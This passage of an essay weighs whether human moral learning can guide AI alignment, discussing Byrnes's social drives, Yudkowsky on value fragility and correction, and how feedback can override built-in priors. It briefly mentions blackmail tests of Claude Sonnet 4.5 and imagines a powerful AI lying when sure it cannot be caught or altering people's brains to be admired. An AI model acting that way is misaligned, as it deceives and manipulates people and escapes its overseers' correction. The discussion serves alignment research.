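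The evidence on whether good behavior generalizes is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behavior in blackmail tests did not fully carry over to unfamiliar situations, though training on ethical reasoning seems to help. Both results come from systems that people could stop.

### What the human record can show

Human moral learning doesn't work every time, though the billions of people who have learned norms seem like strong evidence that it can. People with ordinary upbringings lie, steal and break promises, and Turner and Pope claim only that people care about each other some of the time. Failures may also be harder to contain in AI, because developers can run many copies of one model, and a flaw in the model will be in every copy. If an upbringing goes badly for one child in a hundred, the other 99 can help contain the damage.

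Much of people's good behavior also depends on the people and institutions around them. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) points out that social norms and institutions don't yet constrain AI systems as they do people. A cashier who doesn't steal from the till may be honest, or may fear being caught by the manager or the police. We can't tell how honestly a machine with the same upbringing would behave without that oversight.

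Human learning is also better at passing on norms than at finding good ones. The children in Kanngiesser and colleagues' sorting game enforced whichever rule they had learned. The same ability to learn norms has helped children come to accept slavery where the adults around them did. A machine that learned norms as well as a child does would learn its trainers' norms, including the bad ones.

No person has ever had abilities far beyond everyone else's, so human history can't show how human values would hold up in a machine that did. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) presents this problem as a debate between Byrnes's own pessimism and optimism. His pessimistic side notes that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A machine that was certain nobody could catch it might never have that thought. If it wanted admiration,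 it could alter people's brains to make them admire it.

The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. He adds that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". One ruler, picked because he seems to have turned out well, is weak evidence, and as Byrnes notes, Lee's power was not absolute.

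Defenders of using human moral learning as a guide to alignment say that no bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes. That is a good reason to study how people come to care about one another. But engineers could test larger wings and survive some crashes, while a failed test of a machine more powerful than everyone else might leave no one able to run another.

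### Copying the learner or copying its values

These arguments often confuse two proposals. One is to copy how humans learn, by giving a machine similar drives and experiences and letting its values develop. The other is to copy human values by training the machine to match people's judgments, using whatever process works best. Byrnes mainly works on the first, while reward models and Barnett's function are examples of the second.

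A machine that learned the way a child does would need experiences similar to a child's. Byrnes warns that human drives have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives could produce different behavior in a machine. A machine that copies people's judgments avoids this problem, but it also learns their mistakes and may not revise its values when people revise theirs.

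Byrnes wouldn't copy human drives exactly, either. He describes four, and would leave out two. Sympathy Reward makes people want their friends to be happy, and Approval Reward makes them want their friends to think well of them. The two he would leave out reverse these feelings toward enemies, making people enjoy their enemies' suffering and want to pick fights with them. He also wouldn't rely on sympathy alone, because a machine that cared only about how people feel might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. But removing a drive could have side effects. For example, if a sense of fairness grows out of the same reactions as jealousy, a machine without jealousy might not care about fairness.

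Human sympathy also has arbitrary limits. People can ignore the suffering of a group they have learned to look down on, and children can worry about a teddy bear. People show omission bias and confuse what is common with what is right. Developers have good reason not to reproduce these biases in a machine, even if the biases would help it predict people's judgments from fewer examples.

Some traits that would be useful in a machine are rare in people. Byrnes tentatively favors an AI modeled on a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", because an AI that mainly wants people to like its answers will try to persuade them instead of getting the answers right. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky says he would want a machine to value having little impact on the world and accepting correction from its operators. He argues that it can't learn these values from human text because humans don't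 have them. Another participant replies that people do write about these ideas. Human text could then teach a machine the concepts, but it would contain few examples of people living by them.

Someone still has to decide which human biases are mistakes. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that any standard for improving on human morality must itself come from human minds. The case for a less parochial machine therefore depends on another human value, the belief that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbor's, which many people hold even though they give more to the neighbor.

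Training on human feedback could therefore remove a bias that developers added on purpose. If a machine starts with a strong prior in favor of treating strangers and neighbors equally, enough comparisons that favor neighbors will outweigh it, just as enough visits from repairers outweighed the household robot's prior against an exemption. To keep the bias, developers would have to ask raters to apply the principle they endorse instead of their first reaction, or limit how far comparisons can override the prior.
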